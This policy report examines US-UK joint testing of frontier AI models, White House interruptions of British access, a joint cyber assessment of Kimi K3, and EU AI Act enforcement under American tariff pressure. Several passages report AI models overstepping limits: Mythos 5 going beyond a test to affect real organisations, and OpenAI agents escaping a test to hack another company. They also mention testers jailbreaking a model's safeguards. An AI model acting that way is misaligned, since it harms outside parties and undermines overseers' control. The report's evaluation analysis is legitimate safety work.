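The June cutoff barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two strongest models, and its wording covered the British government's testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing one of the models days earlier. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have worked together since 2024 despite several disputes between their governments. In September 2026 the White House interrupted AISI's early access to American models, the most valuable part of its work.

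### What a joint test involves

The developer usually lets testers send instructions to the model on the company's own servers. It may also switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. The institutes write or choose the tasks, provide the software that lets the model use tools, and run the computers it is supposed to attack. Staff from both institutes then compare scores and decide how much to publish.

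AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). With common software, two teams can run the same task in the same way, so a difference in their scores is more likely to reflect the model than the set-up.

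The developer learns of weaknesses it can fix before release, and AISI has found dozens. The British government gets a few weeks' warning of what the next model can do. CAISI gets a second measurement from people outside its own department, and tasks it did not have to build.

AISI can get very deep access to companies' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. No statute obliges a company to let outsiders run its model this way, and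 doing so takes a good deal of trust.

### The agreements and the new names

On 1 April 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum agreeing to test AI models together. It called for at least one joint test of a publicly available model and for the two sides to consider exchanging staff. Memoranda of this kind are not legally binding. That November, the two countries' AI safety institutes announced their first joint test of a model before its release. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examining its abilities in biology, hacking and software development as well as its safeguards.

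The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in the same month. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Germany and Italy, which Belfield counted, take part through the EU. The network mostly works on methods. In its first exercise, several institutes ran the same questions on one open-weight model to find out why their scores differed. In July 2025 members published a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

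Both governments then narrowed their institutes' purpose. In February 2025 Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes both changes as part of a wider shift towards treating AI as a national security issue. The network also changed its name in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and Britain as coordinator.

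The narrower aims probably helped the cooperation last. An American administration that regarded "safety" as a pretext for censorship could still see the use of measuring whether a model helps people build weapons. But narrowing the aims left the allies without a shared programme on other harms that European law also covers, such as discrimination.

### Two political quarrels

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty governments, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against regulating the industry too heavily, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The split did not harm joint testing between the two countries, since they were on the same side,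 but it made the network of institutes harder to present as a group with a common purpose.

The second quarrel was between the two governments. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025 they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In it they promised to advance the partnership between AISI and CAISI, including by exchanging staff. In December the United States suspended work on the deal. According to press reports, American officials were frustrated that Britain had not moved on its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the revenue of large online companies, or on food rules that keep out some American farm goods.

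This was coercion by the definition used here, since Washington withheld something Britain wanted in order to change British policy on unrelated matters. Washington could do this easily because the deal's text tied the memorandum to progress on a wider trade agreement. But the two institutes had been working together since 2024 without the deal. Suspending it delayed any new money and projects but did not affect the older arrangement. Seven months later, the institutes published their most substantial joint work of 2026.

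### Did AISI keep its access during the cutoff?

AISI had access to Fable 5 before the order of 12 June. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, the head of AISI's red team, Xander Davies, wrote that his staff had found a way past its safeguards "within a few hours of access". Two more days of work had extended the method to some tasks in which the model carries out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised the possibility that this finding had prompted the order, but noted that the Wall Street Journal traced the order to a similar report from Amazon.

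Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the institute could use the models between 12 and 30 June. The order made no exception for allied governments, and the partial release of 26 June covered only American organisations, so AISI very probably lost access unless Commerce gave it a private exemption. Any loss was temporary, since AISI was running Mythos 5 with the safeguards off in July.

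If AISI's finding did contribute to the order, the case is awkward for allied testing, because the British testers would have done their job well and Washington would have responded by cutting off Britain. Developers could also conclude that they may lose the right to sell their product because of an outside test.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Once the weights were public, no government could withdraw the model. The two institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July, a week after the release and three weeks after the cutoff ended. CAISI (2026) reports two main tests.

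ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The model earns credit for the stages it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

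The other test, The Last Ones, was a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a model had to take over in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

| The Last Ones | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |
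| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |

Kimi K3 clearly trailed the American models, but it could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and a route deliberately left through it, so a real company would be a harder target.

The institutes also placed each model on a single scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would succeed about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on this scale is less certain than the others' because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. Ten attempts at the network is also a small sample, since a model with a true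 success rate of 30% would succeed once or not at all in about 15% of sets of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, a version ordinary customers cannot buy.

The result was still useful to defenders, who learned roughly how dangerous the model was before the weights came out. The AI Security Institute has found that leading open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that was six to ten months through most of 2025. A British bank can treat an early test of an American model as advance notice of what anyone will be able to download by the following spring.

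According to a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, Kimi was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from AISI, which had published only on American systems until 2026. The article adds that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Three weeks after the Kimi assessment, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Commerce that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its other results. CAISI's specialists can evidently work fast, but whether outsiders see their results depends on the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order.

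The Kimi assessment is limited evidence that allied testing can withstand political strain. Britain needed no American permission to test a Chinese model, no American company stood to lose from the findings, and Lutnick had made assessing foreign models one of CAISI's jobs. Testing American models is the harder case, and it ran into trouble nearly six weeks later.

### The White House interrupts access

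Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before launch, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company said it was working with the American government to widen access beyond a set of American organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that people in Whitehall and at AISI were concerned. AISI did test OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that same week.

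The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. One called this "our policy with every new frontier model", which seems inconsistent with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all launched on 22 September.

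Nobody reported any demand on Britain, so the episode resembles the June cutoff more than the suspended technology deal. The stated reason also makes some sense. A model that quickly finds software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet used it to check their own software, and each additional group of users is another place it could leak from. But the delay deliberately put allied defenders second in line for access.

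The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the developers could now share their models without defying the administration. They could still refuse, and the White House made no public promise not to repeat the request.

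Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least 40 days from launch. The delay matters because models go out of date quickly. Mythos 5 had been Anthropic's strongest model for only twelve weeks when its successor arrived, so a 40-day wait uses up nearly half of the period in which a test would be most useful to Britain.

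Work on American models continued afterwards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic published parallel studies of the July incident on 23 October. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI tested them with their safeguards off, which required OpenAI's help.

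### Why it survives, and where it can break

Joint testing costs almost nothing, which gives it an advantage over chip controls that depends little on goodwill. Accepting American demands on lithography may cost the Dutch company ASML billions of euros in sales and bring Chinese retaliation, while funding AISI costs the British government some salaries and computing bills. No exporters lobby against joint tests, and China has no obvious way to punish a government for running one. In the compliance model, the loss from cooperating is close to zero, so neither side needs a threat or a reward to keep the other involved.

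Both sides also gain from it. Washington gets labour from AISI, which Bloomberg has called the best-funded government body of its kind and which has recruited talented people from a private sector that pays more. Specialists run the work from week to week, and they can carry on while their ministers argue about food standards, partly because they rarely attract attention. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government gave no running commentary, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The same discretion makes it hard for outsiders to notice when access stops, and the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

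The two sides' contributions are unequal, though. Anyone can copy AISI's software for free, so Britain could not withhold it, whereas Britain could quickly lose its access to American models. CAISI also needs AISI less than it did. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that, according to CNBC's sources, the government now approves the lists of outside partners that get each company's strongest models early. The White House calls this voluntary. If the sources are right, AISI's access depends on an American official as well as on the companies, which used to decide alone.

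Britain has no law that would change this. In a September letter published as House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI developers were still sufficient. Her immediate concern was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. Two days after the White House reversal became public, Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the British and Canadian institutes would work more closely, sharing information on AI risks and possibly exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. The institutes can pool staff and methods, but neither country has a developer comparable to the American ones, so the partnership cannot replace what Washington withheld in September.

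### The EU's legal power to demand access

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and give access for evaluations, which it can carry out itself or through independent experts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. RUSI stresses that these powers rest on published law, whereas the American government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it wants to see first.

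| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Voluntary | Voluntary, though the government can restrict a model's release | Law |
| Usual timing | Before release | Before release | After the model reaches the EU market |
| Can it punish a developer? | No | No, but other parts of its department can | Yes |
| Main weakness | The developer or the White House can stop it | Political control over publication | Developers can keep a model out of Europe |

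The AI Office's legal power can also discourage cooperation. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A company that shows AISI an unfinished model risks embarrassment, but showing the AI Office the same model may give the regulator evidence for a later penalty. So companies have good reason to provide only what the law requires, and the EU's code of practice for developers does not define the "appropriate access" it asks them to give outside evaluators. The AI Office may therefore be more certain than AISI to see a model, but less likely to see it early, with the safeguards off and the developer's engineers helping.

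The law also covers only models that a company offers in Europe. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office would have had little basis for demanding access in September, when AISI had none. If a model were already offered in Europe and Commerce then barred foreigners from it, as it did in June, the AI Office could still order the developer to grant access. The developer would then have to break either European or American law, much as Dresser France did in 1982. An American company would probably obey Washington and pay the European fine.

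## AI rules and technical standards under tariff pressure

Since 2025 Washington has used tariffs and visa bans to press the European Union to soften its digital laws. In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, but mainly for reasons of its own. It kept the laws that American officials complained about most.

### How a standard becomes a way to comply

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applicants or rate borrowers. The law states what these systems must achieve but not how to measure it. For instance, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure or a test.

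The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the missing method. Their joint AI committee drafts it, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks it. If the Commission accepts the text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement, unless somebody shows otherwise. A company may use another method but must prove that it is good enough. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own specifications, which have the same legal effect.

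ISO and IEC, two worldwide standards bodies, run a joint AI committee with American, Chinese and European members, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt its texts. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. It was a poor fit for the AI Act because it lets each organisation set its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The European committee therefore began writing its own standard on quality management.

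The American agency NIST has no vote in Europe's process for setting AI standards. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, reaches Europe indirectly, through American experts at ISO and IEC and through companies that already use it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. American and European methods for handling discrimination, one of the main harms the AI Act addresses, could therefore diverge. But Washington has aimed its tariff threats at European laws and fines, not at technical standards work.

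General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no harmonised standards yet. Their developers can instead follow a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

### What Washington demanded

In the summer of 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports to the United States, on terms set out in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), dated 21 August. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would have made large online companies, most of them American, pay European telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards technology security requirements in line with American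 ones.

The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms treat rivals and customers. The omission was probably deliberate, because the same text names European laws on deforestation, carbon charges at the border and corporate sustainability, and promises to ease their effect on trade. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

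Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a more specific offer in Brussels on 24 November 2025. The United States had been charging 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium since June. Lutnick said Washington was talking to the EU about rolling back its tech rules, and that in exchange "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). Speaking to reporters that day, he asked Europe only to apply the rules in a "more balanced" way, not to remove them (Corlin's *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (2025)). Both versions were coercion, because Lutnick made relief from existing tariffs depend on a change in European policy.

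Within hours, Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). On 5 December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA.

Washington then targeted European companies and individuals. In mid-December the US Trade Representative's office named European firms that could face fees or restrictions in the American market, including the software company SAP and Mistral AI (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy until 2024, and the others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Bahgat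 (2025), in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to "coerce American platforms" into censorship.

Breton no longer had any power over EU policy, so the visa ban was presumably a warning to people who did. The department said it could ban more people if others did "not reverse course", according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*. The Commission asked for an explanation and said it would defend its regulatory autonomy if necessary. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument would have been of little use, because a visa ban on a former official hardly affects trade or investment.

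The threats resumed in the summer of 2026, after the dispute over Greenland. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and in its app store. The next day, according to Hallam (2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*), Trump promised a trade investigation and a "substantial" tariff. He meant to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs once American officials find that a foreign practice is unfair. By then the Supreme Court had ruled against the emergency tariffs he had relied on.

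### What the EU postponed

Also on 24 July, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends its AI Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
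| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

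The Commission had first proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies). Legislators made that the fixed date. The omnibus also reduced overlap with the rules on machinery and gave companies more legal room to use sensitive personal data to look for bias. But it kept the Act's basic approach of stricter rules for riskier uses and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

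### What the EU kept

The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, between the summer's trade deal and the joint statement. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A year later the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

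Three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to make sure evaluations, fines and market bans follow the Commission's questions where necessary. There is no public sign that the Commission has used those stronger powers yet.

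Weak capacity may explain this just as well as American pressure does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had hacked another firm in July.

The DSA and the DMA also remained in force, though Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Lutnick had asked for gentler enforcement, which the Commission could have provided quietly without changing the law. The Commission's fine on Google was about 0.3% of its parent company's 2024 revenue, while European law allows up to 10%. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reflects restraint under pressure or an ordinary judgement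 about the offence.

Washington did not hold firmly to Lutnick's condition. *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (Elvis Nilsson, 2026) reports that the US had delivered about three quarters of the promised cuts in steel and aluminium tariffs by 1 December 2026, although Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) still described steel tariffs as reaching 50% that day. As far as the public record shows, in return the EU adopted tariff cuts of its own in June but did not change the laws Lutnick had complained about.

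Trump's threat over the Google fine has not produced a digital tariff so far either. Greer's office justified the tariff increases it proposed in November by claiming that Europe and other trading partners have too much manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026). The increases could still raise the tariff on some European industries from 15% to 20%. The Commission has until 5 January to comment, according to STVR's *EU Trade Commissioner to Resume US Tariff Negotiations*.

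### Did American pressure cause the delay?

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick's steel offer (Agent Liability EU), so the offer cannot have caused the proposal. Earlier American pressure could have contributed. Vice President Vance had attacked European AI regulation in February, and in August Trump had threatened to restrict chip exports.

The delay also has older, European causes. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet the high-risk requirements in August 2026 without the standards meant to help them comply. The European Parliament (2026) gave this as its reason when it approved the new dates by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Many governments were not ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight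 of the 27 member states had named their main contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

European politicians and companies had also been asking for relief. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a September 2024 report for the Commission that overlapping technology rules, including the AI Act, were holding back European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused. The Swedish and Polish governments had also raised the idea of a delay, and in September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission was already simplifying laws in other areas, and the AI changes were part of its seventh such package.

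For judging whether the Commission was trying to satisfy Washington, the content of the omnibus is better evidence than the dates. If that had been the aim, the Commission would have started with the rules that weigh most heavily on American companies, those on general-purpose models and large platforms. Instead, it postponed rules that also affect European banks, hospitals and machine makers, and strengthened the office that supervises American developers.

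There is some evidence the other way. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. It had been preparing the announcement for some time, so the date proves little, but Commission officials may well have expected American hostility. The EU's promise on network usage fees is clearer evidence, because it appears in a trade deal the EU signed to limit tariffs. The EU gave up little, since no such fees existed. Governments can most easily make unnoticed concessions on rules they have not yet adopted.

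American pressure may therefore have made the Commission quicker or more willing to delay the high-risk rules, but the late standards would very probably have forced a delay anyway.

### Are the rules unfair to American companies?

Greer told reporters in Brussels in 2025 that enforcement was "quite aggressive at times" and that foreign rules should not affect American companies' worldwide revenues. In July 2026 American lawmakers asked Trump to open a trade investigation into the DMA and the DSA, arguing that both single out American firms (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out how an investigation of the DMA might work. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič responds that the rules are the same for every company in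 the European market, whatever its origin.

The EU's digital rules apply the same tests to every company, but they fall mostly on American ones. The Digital Markets Act applies above certain sizes, and of the first seven companies it covered, only TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had no American parent. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and few European companies train models that large. Such a threshold is discriminatory only if Europe chose it to catch American companies or if size is a poor guide to risk. For AI models, size is a rough guide at best, which is a reason to improve the threshold rather than exempt American models.

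Greer's complaint about worldwide revenue is more persuasive. Suppose an American developer earns €30 billion worldwide, €5 billion of it in Europe. The maximum fine under the AI Act is €900 million, or 18% of its European sales. Under the same formula, a European company that earns €1 billion, all of it in Europe, risks at most €30 million, or 3%. The European defence is that a fine based only on European sales might be too small to change the behaviour of a very large company.

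American officials are in an awkward position when they object to the reach of European rules, because Congress is considering a bill that would cover sales between other countries. The AI Act covers foreign developers mainly when they sell in Europe or when people use their systems' output there. The bill, the MATCH Act, would cover machines that a Dutch company sells to China, and the Dutch object to it.

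### What two sets of rules would cost a developer

EU and US rules for the largest AI developers are fairly similar. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires these developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, much as the European code of practice asks them to write a safety framework. One set of tests can support both documents. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that Brussels and Washington are moving closer on AI governance in substance, but that distrust keeps them from cooperating openly. Differences between the rules cause more visible problems for ordinary products.

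Suppose a company sells a tool for sorting job applicants. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 300 qualified people in each group, the tool selects 300 men and 240 women. New York City has required yearly audits of such tools since 2023, and the auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. This tool selects 30% of the men and 24% of the women, a ratio of 0.80. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so the tool just clears that threshold.

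Suppose the eventual European standard looks only at qualified applicants and allows a gap of at most ten percentage points between the rates at which the tool wrongly rejects men and women. The tool selected 270 of the qualified men and 210 of the qualified women, so it wrongly rejected 10% of the men and 30% of the women. It fails this standard because the gap is 20 points.

American employment law forbids separate cut-offs by sex, so the company has to retrain the tool rather than lower the pass mark for women. If the new version selects 30 more qualified women, the European gap falls to ten points and the New York ratio rises to 0.90. One product can satisfy both rules, but the company has to run both tests to confirm that it does.

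It would probably need different data as well. New York's auditors also compare racial and ethnic groups, but European employers seldom record applicants' ethnicity, and American categories would fit those applicants poorly. The omnibus makes it easier to use ethnicity data to look for bias, but someone still has to collect it.

Suppose collecting the data costs €60,000, running and analysing the test €25,000, and writing it up €15,000. If both sides accepted the same test, the company would pay €100,000 plus perhaps €15,000 for a second write-up. Two separate tests would cost €200,000, so divergence adds €85,000 for each version of the tool, or €340,000 a year with four new versions. Microsoft would barely notice the expense, but a start-up with ten employees might have to give up one of the two markets, and many such start-ups would be European.

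Customers face a similar problem. From December 2027, banks that score borrowers with AI, among others, will have to assess how it affects people's fundamental rights. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026, and these customers must use it once it is final. A bank that had written a thorough risk assessment for American purposes could reuse the analysis but would still have to fill in the European form.

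## Could Europe do without American AI technology?

The European Union writes its own rules for AI, but the chips, cloud services and models that those rules cover are mostly American. European governments have twice built their own version of a technology they had relied on the United States for, first a satellite launcher and then a navigation system. Both projects worked, but AI would be harder to copy.

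### Ariane and Galileo

In the late 1960s France and West Germany began developing Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites, which they planned to launch on a European rocket, Europa. Europa failed repeatedly, so they turned to NASA. Washington agreed to launch the satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international consortium that American interests dominated. American rockets put them into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

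By then European governments had approved their own launcher, Ariane. In July 1973 they agreed to spend about 2 billion French francs on it, roughly €2 billion at today's prices, with France paying more than 60%. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the late 1980s it had about half of the commercial launch market. The American condition on Symphonie helped French officials who already wanted a launcher for defence, prestige and trade. West Germany was less keen. It agreed partly because the same deal funded Spacelab, a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle, so the meeting that approved a launcher independent of NASA also led to closer cooperation with it.

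EU ministers approved Galileo in March 2002 over American objections. Washington argued that its own system, GPS, was free and good enough. It also feared that Galileo's signals would overlap with a new military GPS signal, so that American forces could not jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming their own signal. In June 2004, the EU agreed to move its signals away from the military one, and both sides adopted a common civilian signal, which makes it easy for one phone to use both systems.

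The EU had expected Galileo to cost about €3.4 billion and to start operating in 2008, with private companies paying two thirds of the deployment cost. Talks with the companies collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers paid for everything. The first services began in December 2016. By 2020 the EU had budgeted more than €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system.

Staying independent also took continued effort. Europe retired its Ariane 5 rocket in 2023 before the successor was ready, and it had already lost the use of Russian rockets after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 the EU therefore launched four Galileo satellites on rockets from the American company SpaceX.

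### Europe's position at each layer

**Lithography.** Europe is strongest in lithography, because only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The weak point is the light source, which comes from San Diego. ASML bought Cymer, the company that developed it, for about €2 billion in 2013, because the source was too weak for mass production. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume only around 2019. Moving the work to Europe should be easier than developing the source was, since ASML owns the designs. But many of the engineers are American, and Washington could forbid the transfer of the technology. A move might take five years and a few billion euros with American consent, and much longer without it.

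**Chip manufacture.** The EU makes about 10.5% of the world's chips, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. Nearly all the leading-edge chips it uses, including those for AI, come from American and Asian suppliers. The first EU Chips Act, in 2023, aimed to raise the EU's share to 20% by 2030. It attracted €52 billion of public and private investment, but other regions were investing too, so it only kept Europe's share steady. Intel scrapped a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden for more than €10 billion, but it will make older types of chip for cars and machinery.

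The European Commission now wants a first European factory for leading-edge chips and puts its cost at about €30 billion. The EU law that would support the factory will probably not pass before the second half of 2027. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there around the end of 2024, using a process it had already mastered. At that pace, the European factory would open around 2032. No European company has a leading-edge process, so the operator would almost certainly be TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and Washington could still put pressure on the operator and its supply of American tools.

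**AI chips.** According to Science|Business, companies that design chips and pay others to make them earn about half of the world's chip revenue, and European companies get less than 1% of that market. Pierre Chastanet, who heads the Commission's microelectronics unit, said that a data centre needs processors, AI accelerators and memory, "exactly the three categories" that Europe lacks. Accelerators, such as those Nvidia sells, are chips built for the calculations that AI models run on.

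European start-ups are working on alternatives, but the sums invested are small. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) report that one arm of the EU's Chips Fund has used its whole €300 million budget on 24 start-ups, and that another has helped 31 companies raise €116 million. By comparison, Nvidia spent nearly $13 billion on research in the year to January 2025. A European rival would also have to persuade developers to leave Nvidia's software, which they have used for well over a decade. Ten years and tens of billions of euros would be an optimistic estimate for building such a rival.

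**Data centres.** The EU has about 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission wants to at least triple it by 2035, with some €300 billion of investment by 2036. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the strongest AI systems.

A country that builds data centres at home does not necessarily control them. American law can oblige an American company to hand over data wherever its servers are, including in Europe. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value of those meant for AI. Companies from the host country operated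 only 11% by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Leaving those projects out would raise the American share to about three quarters, but that is probably too high, because well-known American operators are easier to identify than local ones. The sample ends in September 2024 and gives no separate figure for Europe.

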